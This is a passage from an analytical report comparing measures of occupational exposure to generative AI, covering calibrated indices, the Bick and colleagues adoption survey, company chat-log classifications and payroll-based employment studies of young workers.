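Some of lawyers' task scores rise from the benchmark to the calibrated index, and others fall. In the benchmark, preparing legal briefs and presenting cases to judges and juries each score 0.5 because both were rated tool-dependent. In the calibrated index, preparing briefs scores 1 and presenting cases scores 0. If the two tasks took equally long, their average would be 0.5 in both measures, so the occupation score would not show a change that matters to a lawyer deciding what to delegate.

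Mouchel and colleagues converted their calibrated scores back into the three classes and compared them with the benchmark for 18,203 occupation-task pairs. About 35 percent of the pairs had a different label, and the benchmark had called most of these tool-dependent. Of all the pairs the benchmark had called tool-dependent, 41 percent became unexposed, 41 percent stayed tool-dependent and 18 percent became directly exposed.

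The new labels are not always better. Maintaining a professional license is one of the few tasks that moved from unexposed to directly exposed, although the delay comes from the licensing authority, not the paperwork.

### The shift toward better-paid workers

These revisions also change which income groups appear exposed. Mouchel and colleagues divided US workers into five groups of roughly equal size by the median wage of their occupation.

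| Median wage in the occupation | Average exposure, benchmark | Average exposure, calibrated | Above 0.5, benchmark | Above 0.5, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000–30,000 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| $30,000–38,000 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| $38,000–49,000 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| $49,000–77,000 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| $77,000–202,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 34.2% | 38.4% |

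Average exposure in the best-paid fifth is 2.8 times as high as in the lowest-paid fifth in the benchmark, and 4.9 times as high in the calibrated index. The absolute difference hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.33, because the calibrated index lowers both averages by about the same amount.

Changing the measure would change who qualifies for a retraining program that selects occupations scoring above 0.5. The number of eligible workers would fall from about 1.2 million to about 130,000 in the lowest-paid fifth and rise from about 8.9 million to 10 million in the best-paid fifth.

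Calibration raises the ratio more than evidence does. The ratio is 2.9 with neither, 3.9 with evidence alone, and 4.7 with calibration alone. People use Claude mostly for computer work and other knowledge work, so calibration favors models that give low scores to everything else. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version to anyone who wants to measure what AI can do rather than who uses it. That seems right, although the uncalibrated version has a milder form of the same problem. Its news articles cover office work much better than physical work, so some low scores may reflect a lack of coverage.

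### Seven measures and their relationship with pay

Comparisons across a wider range of measures also show that results depend on the method. According to an ILO brief, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared occupational wages with several exposure scores, including three not yet discussed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked crowd workers how suitable O\*NET's detailed work activities were for machine learning. Webb, and later Septiandri and colleagues, compared the text of AI patents with task descriptions.

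| Measure | What it scores | Basis of the score | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Researchers' labels, extended by a classifier | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Detailed work activities | Crowd workers | −0.07 |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Tasks | Patents | 0.18 |
| Webb | Tasks | Patents | 0.27 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2023 version | Tasks | GPT-4 | 0.28 |
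| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Human raters and GPT-4 | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Crowd workers | 0.54 |

Whether a measure scores tasks doesn't explain how its exposure scores correlate with pay. The strongest negative and positive correlations both come from measures that do not score tasks. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would be hard to automate, so well-paid occupations received low scores. Felten and colleagues linked AI applications to cognitive abilities, which well-paid occupations use a lot, so those occupations received high scores. The four task measures all correlate positively with pay, but the strongest correlation is more than twice the weakest.

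The technology each measure covers matters at least as much. Frey and Osborne's work predates generative AI by a decade, and patents include many inventions unrelated to chatbots. Because some of the measures cover different technologies, the change from the top of the table to the bottom is not evidence that AI has moved up the pay scale.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also rescaled the measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The average has a correlation of 0.30 with wages and puts business, financial, computer and mathematical occupations among the most exposed. The ILO brief cautions that rescaling does not make the measures equivalent. The correlation is moderate partly because the average combines a measure that gives much higher exposure scores to low-paid occupations with one that gives much higher scores to well-paid ones.

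### Tasks and general work activities

The level of detail could still have an effect that such comparisons hide. Steele and Cruz (2026) allow a closer look in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, because they built half of their index from tasks and half from general work activities. They wanted to give students and career counselors a clearer signal than the conflicting measures offered. The task half uses 1.9 million requests to Claude from one week in August 2025. The activity half uses ChatGPT data, which OpenAI had published only for O\*NET's 41 general activities.

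Steele and Cruz had to decide how much exposure a given amount of use implies. They assumed that AI could do 80 percent of the tasks people most often brought to Claude. About 85 percent of all tasks never appeared in the data, and they assumed AI could do 5 percent of those. They assumed lower rates for ChatGPT because each general activity mixes many kinds of tasks.

| | Claude half | ChatGPT half |
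|---|---|---|
| Unit | 17,659 tasks | 41 general activities |
| Assumed exposure of a unit | 5 to 80% | 5 to 30% |
| Weights within an occupation | Equal | Importance |
| Occupation scores | 5 to 62% | 27 to 40% |
| Average occupation score | 14.5% | 32.7% |

The ChatGPT scores are puzzlingly high. No activity has an assumed exposure above 30 percent, so no weighted average of the activities can exceed 30 percent. The description of the method suggests an explanation. Steele and Cruz scaled the importance weights to add up to 100, multiplied each activity's exposure by its weight, and divided the total by 41, the number of activities. A weighted average would divide the total by 100, so this procedure makes every score about 2.4 times too high.

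Dividing the published scores by 2.4 lowers their average to about 13 percent, close to the Claude half's 14.5 percent, so the apparent difference in level disappears. But it also narrows their range even further, to about 11 to 16 percent, a spread of about 5 percentage points compared with 57 for the Claude half.

Scores based on general activities tend to be similar because every occupation has the same 41 activities and only the weights differ. Suppose that getting information has an exposure of 30 percent and handling objects has an exposure of 5 percent. An office occupation gives them importance ratings of 4 and 2, and a warehouse occupation gives them 3 and 5. Their scores are

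(4 × 30 + 2 × 5) / 6 = 22 percent

(3 × 30 + 5 × 5) / 8 = 14 percent

When exposure is scored by general work activities, a warehouse worker gets a good deal of it from "getting information", even if that means reading labels on boxes. Reading labels gets the same rating as reading contracts, whereas scoring individual tasks could rate it much lower.

The lower assumed rates also narrow the range of the activity scores. The rates for tasks span 75 percentage points, and those for activities span 25. If this were the only difference, the activity scores would span about a third as much as the task scores, or 19 points, but they span about 5. The coarser unit probably accounts for much of the remaining narrowing, but the two sets of scores also use different weights and come from people using different AI services.

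The narrow range of the ChatGPT scores also affects the combined index, which Steele and Cruz calculate as a simple average of the two halves. The published Claude scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points and the ChatGPT scores only 2.2, so an occupation's position in the combined ranking depends mostly on its Claude score. The researchers could have given both sources a similar influence by standardizing the two halves before averaging them.

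### Stable rankings and unstable jobs

Broad rankings of occupations change little under many of these choices. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, compares three indices across 130 occupational groups. Two use US data, including the ability index by Felten and colleagues, and the third is the ILO's 2025 index. The rank correlation is 0.92 between the two US-based indices and 0.81 to 0.83 between each of them and the ILO's. The ILO index does not use American tasks, so a shared task list can't fully explain the similar rankings. However, averaging occupations within the 130 groups hides many disagreements about individual occupations.

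Steele and Cruz likewise found that the scores by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues were among the most closely related of the seven measures they compared. The first uses 52 abilities and the second about 19,000 tasks. Scoring individual tasks may therefore add little to a rough ranking of occupations. Both scores measure what AI is capable of, which seems to matter more than whether they are based on abilities or tasks.

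The calibrated index and the 2023 benchmark also rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, even though about a third of the task labels changed. But the correlation drops to 0.54 when only direct exposure is counted, because much of the agreement in the usual ranking comes from tasks that would need additional software. An employer who wants to know where a chatbot without additional software could help this year can't rely on the two measures to give similar lists.

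The top of each ranking is less stable than the overall order. Steele and Cruz list the two most exposed occupations in six measures.

| Measure | Most exposed | Second most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Steele and Cruz | Data warehousing specialists | Business intelligence analysts |
| Eloundou and colleagues, automation score | Telephone operators | Telemarketers |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counselors | Financial examiners |
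| Webb | Wastewater treatment operators | Civil engineering technicians |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Mechanical drafters | Morticians |
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers | Insurance underwriters |

Telemarketers are the only occupation to appear on two lists, those of Frey and Osborne and of Eloundou and colleagues, whose scores are otherwise uncorrelated. Agreement on a famous example is therefore poor evidence that two measures agree in general. Small samples are another problem when measuring individual jobs. Four of the six occupations that Henseke and colleagues name as the most or least exposed in Britain have fewer than 40 workers in the survey, which partly explains why their positions shift.

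None of these comparisons changes only the level of detail. Mouchel and colleagues kept the tasks fixed but changed the evidence and weights. The ILO changed its task data, raters and categories between 2023 and 2025. Steele and Cruz combined the Claude data at both levels and found that the results were sensitive to the choice, but this tested how to group records of use, not how to judge exposure. For earlier automation technology, the fall from 38 to 9 percent came from a more direct comparison of occupations and individual jobs, though statistical shrinkage could explain part of it.

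A cleaner test for generative AI would have the same models rate each occupation separately from its title, general activities, detailed activities and tasks, using the same rubric and evidence each time. It would also need weights that represent working time at every level, because using importance ratings for activities and time shares for tasks would again make the measures differ in weighting as well as in level of detail. O\*NET already links the levels, and language models can produce the ratings cheaply, so the hard part would be finding comparable weights.

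## Comparing exposure scores with records of AI use

If finer exposure scores predicted AI use better than coarser ones, there would be a reason to accept their extra errors. Researchers can check this using surveys of what workers use AI for and logs of conversations with AI systems. Neither source can establish whether an exposure score is correct, because exposure concerns what AI could do. For example, a law firm that bans chatbots may employ paralegals with high exposure but no recorded AI use.

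### A survey that records use by activity

Bick and colleagues ran the first US survey to measure generative AI use for individual activities. They surveyed about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves (August and November 2025, February and May 2026). Across the four waves, almost 14,000 respondents were workers.

Asking every worker about thousands of activities was impractical, so each worker first typed in a job title, which the researchers matched to an occupation. The survey then listed the ten detailed work activities that O\*NET rates most important for that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work also ticked the ones they regularly use it for. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers performing it who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues call these activities tasks, but they are one level more general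 than O\*NET's task statements, which the researchers considered too long and technical for a survey.

The answers probably understate AI use, because workers may not notice AI that is built into other software. The lists also leave out activities below the top ten. But adoption rates are fairly consistent between waves, with correlations of about 0.8 for occupations and about 0.75 for activities.

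In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four waves, adoption exceeded 20 percent in more than 80 percent of occupations but exceeded 70 percent in only about 15 percent. The rate was 87 percent among computer and information research scientists and 5 percent among animal caretakers. Among activities, the highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

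An occupation can have a higher rate of AI use than any of its activities, because a worker counts as a user if they use AI for just one of them. Suppose everyone in an occupation performs five activities and has an independent 30 percent chance of using AI for each. The share who use it for at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent. In reality the share would be lower, because the same people tend to use AI for several activities.

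### How well each score fits

Bick and colleagues compared these adoption rates with six exposure scores. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score explains, from 0 percent if the two are unrelated to 100 percent if adoption follows the score exactly. The last column covers O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, for which only the scores by Eloundou and colleagues were available.

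| Score | What it rates | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | 53% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | Tasks | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | Tasks | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | Tasks | 23% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | Tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Detailed work activities | 1% | |

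The ability index by Felten and colleagues, which doesn't use task statements, fits the records of AI use slightly better than the best task-based score. Rating about 19,000 tasks therefore brought no visible advantage in predicting which occupations use AI. But the difference of three percentage points doesn't show that abilities are the better unit, since the two measures also differ in their raters, dates and assumptions about AI.

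How well an exposure score matches records of AI use depends heavily on how much credit it gives tool-dependent tasks. The three scores by Eloundou and colleagues use the same GPT-4 labels from 2023, but α, which gives these tasks no credit, explains 5 percent of the variation in recorded AI use across occupations, while ζ, which gives them full credit, explains 50 percent. One likely reason is that ordinary chatbots can now do much of what the rubric counted as tool-dependent in 2023.

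### From occupations to individual workers

The fit is much weaker for individuals. Occupation explains 17.6 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI. The index by Felten and colleagues explains 8.6 percent and ζ explains 8.1 percent, so each captures a little under half of what occupation explains.

These percentages look low partly because each worker either uses AI or doesn't. Imagine two equally large occupations, one in which 60 percent of workers use AI and one in which 20 percent do. The overall rate is 40 percent, so the variance between workers is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each occupation is 0.2 away from the overall rate, so the variance between occupations is 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. Occupation therefore explains

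0.04 / 0.24 = 17 percent

Suppose two occupations have the same number of workers, and 60 percent of workers in the first use AI, three times the 20 percent rate in the second. An exposure score that predicted both rates perfectly would explain 100 percent of the variation across occupations but only 17 percent of the variation across workers. An occupation score can therefore be useful for comparing groups but a poor guide to whether any one person uses AI.

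Bick and colleagues also tried to predict whether a worker uses AI for a particular activity.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| ζ score | 2.8% |
| Activity | 10.7% |
| Occupation | 11.1% |
| Activity and demographics | 12.7% |
| Activity and the worker's identity | 44.0% |

The last two rows leave out workers who perform only one activity. Without them, the activity alone explains 11.2 percent.

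Knowing someone's occupation is thus about as informative as knowing which activity they are performing, as the gap of 0.4 percentage points is too small to matter. The two overlap because the survey chose each worker's list of activities by occupation, and the table doesn't show how much the activity would add once the occupation is known. Still, activity scores can explain only a little of who uses AI, because even a perfect score for each activity could not explain more than the activity itself does, about 11 percent.

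Adding the worker's identity raises the share of variation explained from about 11 to 44 percent. Identity covers everything that stays the same across a worker's activities, including skill with AI, the employer's rules and a habit of ticking many boxes. Part of the increase is almost automatic, because someone who never uses AI at work has a "no" for every activity. Suppose half of all workers never use it and the rest use it for a random half of their activities. Each worker's average rate of use would then explain a third of the variation, even though the users don't favor any activity over another.

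Age, sex, race and education add only 1.5 percentage points, so differences between demographic groups are not the main reason. Bick and colleagues describe the decision with a simple model in which worker *i* uses AI for activity *t* if the productivity gain *g*<sub>t</sub> is at least as large as the cost:

*g*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *μ*<sub>t</sub> + *ξ*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

The first cost, *μ*<sub>t</sub>, such as a ban on entering confidential data, is the same for everyone who performs the activity. The second, *ξ*<sub>i</sub>, is the worker's own reluctance or inexperience across all activities. The third is specific to the combination of worker and activity. Exposure scores estimate the gain but none of the costs.

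Experience may make AI easier for a worker to use. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more activities than newer users. Bick and colleagues also estimate that when the share of a worker's other activities done with AI rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given activity rises by 5 to 7 points. But when they compared workers only within detailed occupations, the estimate fell to about 1 point and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Learning is a plausible explanation, but enthusiasts may simply take up AI earlier and use it for more things.

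These results don't settle which level of detail is best for measuring exposure. The survey asks about activities one level broader than task statements. It also doesn't record how many hours a worker spends using AI for each activity, so a paralegal who drafts one letter a week with AI is recorded the same way as one who drafts with it all day. Bick and colleagues also didn't test a score for individual jobs, such as the British index by Henseke and colleagues. Such a score might predict use better than an occupation score because it reflects which activities each worker performs, but it would still miss differences between people who perform the same ones.

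### Receptionists, executives and other mismatches

Bick and colleagues looked for the largest gaps by predicting each occupation's adoption rate from the average relationship between ζ and AI use.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
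| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Many of the occupations with less use than predicted are clerical. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have little technical training or incentive to experiment, and that fixed procedures and privacy rules may keep AI out of their work. They think people in occupations with unexpectedly high use tend to have more freedom to decide how they work. The survey has no direct data on any of these explanations.

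The scores may also overstate receptionists' exposure. Much of the job takes place face to face at a desk, and when Mouchel and colleagues revised the 2023 ratings, they lowered them most for work that involves physical effort or live interaction. If receptionists' true exposure is well below their ζ score, part of the 46-point gap comes from an error in the score rather than a barrier to adoption.

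Some of the surprises at the other end may be due to chance. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and an estimate of 60 percent from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The finding that 61 percent of construction equipment operators use generative AI is hard to believe without a larger sample.

A survey of workers can also miss AI that their employer uses in their place. If a clinic installs an AI phone system that books appointments, its receptionist can truthfully report never using AI. Records from AI companies can include this use.

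### How companies turn conversations into exposure scores

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published studies that link conversations with their AI systems to O\*NET. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods used by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Company | Conversations | Model that classified them | Matched to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 1 million, with Claude | Claude | Tasks |
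| Microsoft | About 200,000, with Copilot | GPT-4o | Intermediate work activities |
| OpenAI | About 1 million, with ChatGPT | GPT-5 mini | Intermediate work activities |

Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations, while OpenAI classifies each message a user sends, using the ten preceding messages as context. A long exchange about one contract therefore counts once in Anthropic's and Microsoft's data but many times in OpenAI's.

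Massenkoff and McCrory used the Claude data to build Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure", one of the two usage measures behind the BLS categories. It is meant to show which of the tasks that AI could speed up already involve automated use at work. Mouchel and colleagues write the score of task *i* as a product of three factors:

*r*<sub>i</sub> = *u*<sub>i</sub> · *f*<sub>i</sub> · *h*<sub>i</sub>

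- *u*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and 0 otherwise.
- *f*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the task's β score from 2023 is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- *h*<sub>i</sub> runs from 0.5, if people only work on the task together with Claude, to 1, if they hand it over completely.

The last factor relies on a further classification of each conversation as automation or augmentation. As Steele and Cruz explain, Anthropic counts a request as automation if the user gives Claude a task to complete with little or no further input. It counts a request as augmentation if the user asks for feedback, learns about a subject or refines a draft with Claude. In the data from August 2025, about 40 percent of requests from individual users were automation, compared with 70 percent of those sent through the API, the interface that companies use to build Claude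 into their own software.

An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by estimated time shares. Here is an invented occupation with four tasks.

| Task | Time share | Uses of Claude | β in 2023 | *h* | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

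The occupation's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. People often hand the third task to Claude, but it adds nothing to the score because the 2023 raters thought AI couldn't speed it up. Without that filter, the occupation would score 0.75.

In practice the filter removes little use. Anthropic found that 97 percent of observed Claude use was for tasks with a β of at least 0.5. But the remaining 3 percent may include the tasks where AI has improved most since 2023. Until someone updates the old ratings, the measure will leave out this use no matter how common it becomes. The filter also builds in some agreement between the measure and the 2023 scores, so the two are not independent, as Mouchel and colleagues point out.

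The threshold of 100 uses also doesn't account for how common a task is. It is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, which implies roughly 4 million observations in total. A rare task could miss the threshold even if everyone who does it uses Claude, and a very common task could pass even if only a small share of the people who do it use Claude. Use above the threshold doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't measure how heavily people rely on AI.

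A zero in the usage records can mean several things. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, a task with a β of 1 for which it has seen no use of Claude. Pharmacies and clinics may do this without AI, or with specialized software. Researchers can also add zeros when they process the data. Demirer and colleagues found 3,364 O\*NET tasks in an earlier release of the Claude data, but for 1,066 of them Anthropic had filtered out every conversation from the breakdown by type of use. The researchers treated those 1,066 tasks as manual, along with all the tasks that never appeared in the data.

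Under this measure, 30 percent of US workers have zero exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. Claude covers 33 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 94 percent under β. The most exposed occupations look rather different in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

| Occupation | Work covered by Claude, Anthropic | Workers who use generative AI, survey |
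|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | 81% |
| Customer service representatives | 67–75% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | 27% |

The columns measure different things, so they needn't match. For example, Anthropic reports that the main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in its API traffic, which suggests that companies are building AI into customer service software. The representatives might not use that software themselves, and some of it may answer customers in their place. A survey of workers would then show low adoption even though AI already does much of the occupation's work.

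Microsoft's measure, by Tomlinson and colleagues, doesn't depend on the 2023 ratings. When a Copilot conversation matches several intermediate work activities, the researchers divide it equally among them. They score the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone asks how to fill in a customs form, the goal is to complete the form and the AI's action is to explain. This helps separate the work people get help with from the work AI performs. But because the measure classifies conversations by activity, it can't distinguish gathering information for a lawsuit from gathering it for a shopping list.

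### Chats without an occupation

The number of chats about an activity is also a poor guide to how many workers use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write it as the product

*C*<sub>t</sub> = *ω*<sub>t</sub> · *a*<sub>t</sub> · *n*<sub>t</sub>

where *ω*<sub>t</sub> is the activity's share of all work, *a*<sub>t</sub> its adoption rate and *n*<sub>t</sub> the number of chats needed each time. Suppose activity A makes up 10 percent of work, has an adoption rate of 20 percent and needs one chat. Activity B makes up 2 percent of work, has an adoption rate of 50 percent and needs ten chats. B then produces five times as many chats as A, although only half as much work is done with AI (1 percent of all work, against 2 percent).

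A more serious problem is that the classifier is usually given the conversation but not the user's occupation, and O\*NET defines many activities by their purpose. When an economics professor asks AI to analyze data for a paper, the matching O\*NET activity is researching topics in the professor's area of expertise. A classifier given only the data may choose an activity about identifying trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues argue that chats are therefore concentrated in a few activities with generic names.

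The table shows the most common activity in each source and its share of all recorded AI use. The last column shows the share of US workers in occupations for which O\*NET lists the activity.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
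| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 43.0% |

Over 15 percent of OpenAI's chats are labeled as editing, while only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list editing. Far more people than that edit documents, but for most of them O\*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

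The survey's figure for editing can't be treated as correct, because the survey's design almost guarantees a low one. Workers saw only activities from their own occupation's list, so someone who edits reports with AI would probably have ticked "prepare reports". In earlier waves, which asked about basic activities instead, writing was the most common use of AI, as in OpenAI's data. People may well edit a lot with AI, as the chat records suggest, and the only error may be in which occupations that editing is assigned to.

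That error can distort occupation scores calculated from chats. Suppose that 100 lawyers and one editor each ask ChatGPT to improve a document, and that O\*NET lists editing as a task for editors but not for lawyers. If the classifier labels all 101 chats as editing, they all count toward the score for editors and none count toward the score for lawyers.

Some classifiers are designed to accept loose matches between conversations and occupational tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which uses the public chat collection WildChat, instructs its model to keep any task whose core skill overlaps with the conversation, even if the subject differs. A student's question about a chemical equilibrium can count toward an occupational task of calculating amounts of chemicals. This catches real uses that people describe in everyday language, but it makes false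 matches more likely.

Across the 332 activities, the survey's shares have a correlation of 0.34 with Anthropic's, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations between the companies' own data are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38. A few very large categories cause much of this disagreement. When researchers compare only the order of the activities, the correlations between companies rise to between 0.62 and 0.69. When Bick and colleagues grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 0.38 to 0.94, but Microsoft's data still matched the others poorly. Confusion between similar activities therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, and differences between the companies' users probably contribute. The Anthropic data also come from a March 2025 release, before the survey's first wave on activities.

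### Newer data on who the users are

Yin and Ogut show that the mix of occupations in Claude conversations differs greatly from the mix of US jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations and 52 percent of enterprise ones, but only 3.4 percent of employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations. To correct for this mismatch, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its ratio of conversations to employment.

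The correction assumes that these shares describe the users, but they come from the content of the conversations. A marketing manager who asks Claude to write code counts as a programmer. The share for programmers may be high because programmers are overrepresented among the users or because many other people ask for code, and reweighting can't separate the two explanations.

Anthropic (2026) provides a partial check in its June report on Claude use, which links a survey of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Session content is a good guide to occupation for computer and mathematical workers, who make up roughly 30 percent of respondents, since tasks from those occupations make up a similar share of use. It is a poor guide for managers, who are 23 percent of respondents, because management tasks account for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers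 use Claude mostly for things other than management. An occupation score based on content would assign most of that use to other occupations. The nearly sixfold gap is hard to attribute to the sample alone, although the respondents are not typical workers, or even typical users. Only 12 percent are women, and the researchers excluded people with fewer than five sessions.

The survey also asked people what share of their own tasks AI could do on its own. Their answers rise with both observed exposure and the 2023 scores, and generally lie between the two. Anthropic suggests that the answers exceed observed exposure because not everyone does every task in an occupation and because the survey mainly reached people who use AI a lot. The answers also reflect what people think AI can do rather than recorded use.

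OpenAI has also started to address the missing occupations. According to Bick and colleagues, its researchers Chin and Richmond now label widely shared tasks such as editing as generic instead of assigning them to an occupation. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) go further and link messages to the job titles that companies record for their ChatGPT Enterprise users. Their task sample contains 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations. The most common uses are writing, communication and synthesizing information. Early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones, and occupation scores would not show this difference.

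Job titles let researchers count a lawyer's editing as part of a lawyer's work. But Chatterji and colleagues group the titles into broad classes and sort the messages with their own task list, so their results don't translate directly into O\*NET scores. Many users have no usable title, and the data cover only organizations that pay for this product. Combining recorded job titles with O\*NET's occupation-specific tasks would come closer to what the survey measures, and would draw on data from millions of messages instead of 14,000 workers.

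## What exposure scores can show about employment

Most studies of AI and employment attach an occupation's exposure score to records of individual workers, then compare how high-scoring and low-scoring occupations have changed since generative AI spread. Some find a large shortfall in jobs for young people. Others find no effect, or a decline that began before ChatGPT.

### The usual comparison

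Researchers give each worker the score of their occupation, count the workers in each occupation every month and estimate an equation such as

log *E*<sub>kt</sub> = *a*<sub>k</sub> + *d*<sub>t</sub> + *b* · *S*<sub>k</sub> · *P*<sub>t</sub> + *e*<sub>kt</sub>

Here *E*<sub>kt</sub> is employment in occupation *k* in month *t*, *S*<sub>k</sub> is the exposure score, and *P*<sub>t</sub> is 0 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 1 afterwards. The term *a*<sub>k</sub> captures permanent differences between occupations, *d*<sub>t</sub> captures changes that affect all occupations equally, and *e*<sub>kt</sub> is the remainder. The coefficient of interest, *b*, measures the change in employment in high-scoring occupations relative to low-scoring ones. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

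Suppose that employment falls from 100 to 90 in an exposed occupation and rises from 100 to 110 in a less exposed one. The exposed occupation then has 18 percent fewer workers than if it had grown as fast as the other (90 instead of 110). But total employment is still 200, and the ten missing workers may have taken jobs in the other occupation. Comparing the two occupations counts each of these moves twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other. It would also miss any job losses that AI caused equally in both.

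The shortfall measures the effect of AI only if both occupations would have grown at the same rate without it. That is a strong assumption, because exposed workers differ from others in many ways. In the survey data that Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure in the months before ChatGPT's release, and they were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

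The average for a group of occupations can also hide opposite trends. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. The group includes customer service representatives, who lost many jobs, and medical secretaries, whose numbers grew quickly.

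Because each occupation has one fixed score, the design also can't detect changes within an occupation. If the number of paralegals falls, for example, the study can't show whether the jobs that disappeared involved mostly legal research or mostly client interviews.

### Young workers on US payrolls

The best-known result comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who analyze monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by GPT-4's β ratings from 2023. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

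1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19 percent

Employment of young workers fell in the more exposed occupations, but growth in the less exposed ones offset most of the decline, so total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent. The gap between more and less exposed occupations arose because employers hired fewer young workers into the exposed ones. Young workers already in those jobs didn't leave more often than before. Older workers show no comparable gap.

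The 19 percent was calculated differently from the 16 percent that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in November, so it does not update that figure. The 16 percent came from a model that compared workers within the same firm, to remove shocks such as a bad year for one employer. The 19 percent comes from a simpler measure, by which the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since.

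The within-firm estimates have become less clear. The table compares the first version of the paper with the latest data, using the same statistical method and rules for including firms. Changes are relative to the least exposed group, in log points, which are close to percentages.

| Workers aged 22–25 | August 2025 version | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group | −11.7 | −5.3 |
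| Second most exposed group | −10.5 | −12.8 |

The estimate for the most exposed group has halved and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Between the two versions, the researchers added almost a year of data, improved the crosswalk from ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores, and filled in some missing codes. About 30 percent of the sample had no job title. The researchers say the within-firm results are more sensitive to these changes than the simple comparison is. The exposure ratings stayed the same, so assigning workers to the right occupation may matter as much as scoring the occupation well.

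Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points lower in the national American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where growth for the most exposed young workers was 7.4 points lower in the payroll data but 24.5 points higher in the survey.

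Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference, since the overall survey gap is 4.7 points without the weights. ADP's clients in the sample also tend to be large firms, and young people may have found similar jobs at small ones. The 19 percent figure is well documented for the firms in this sample, but it's a poor estimate for the whole country.

### Unemployment and job advertisements

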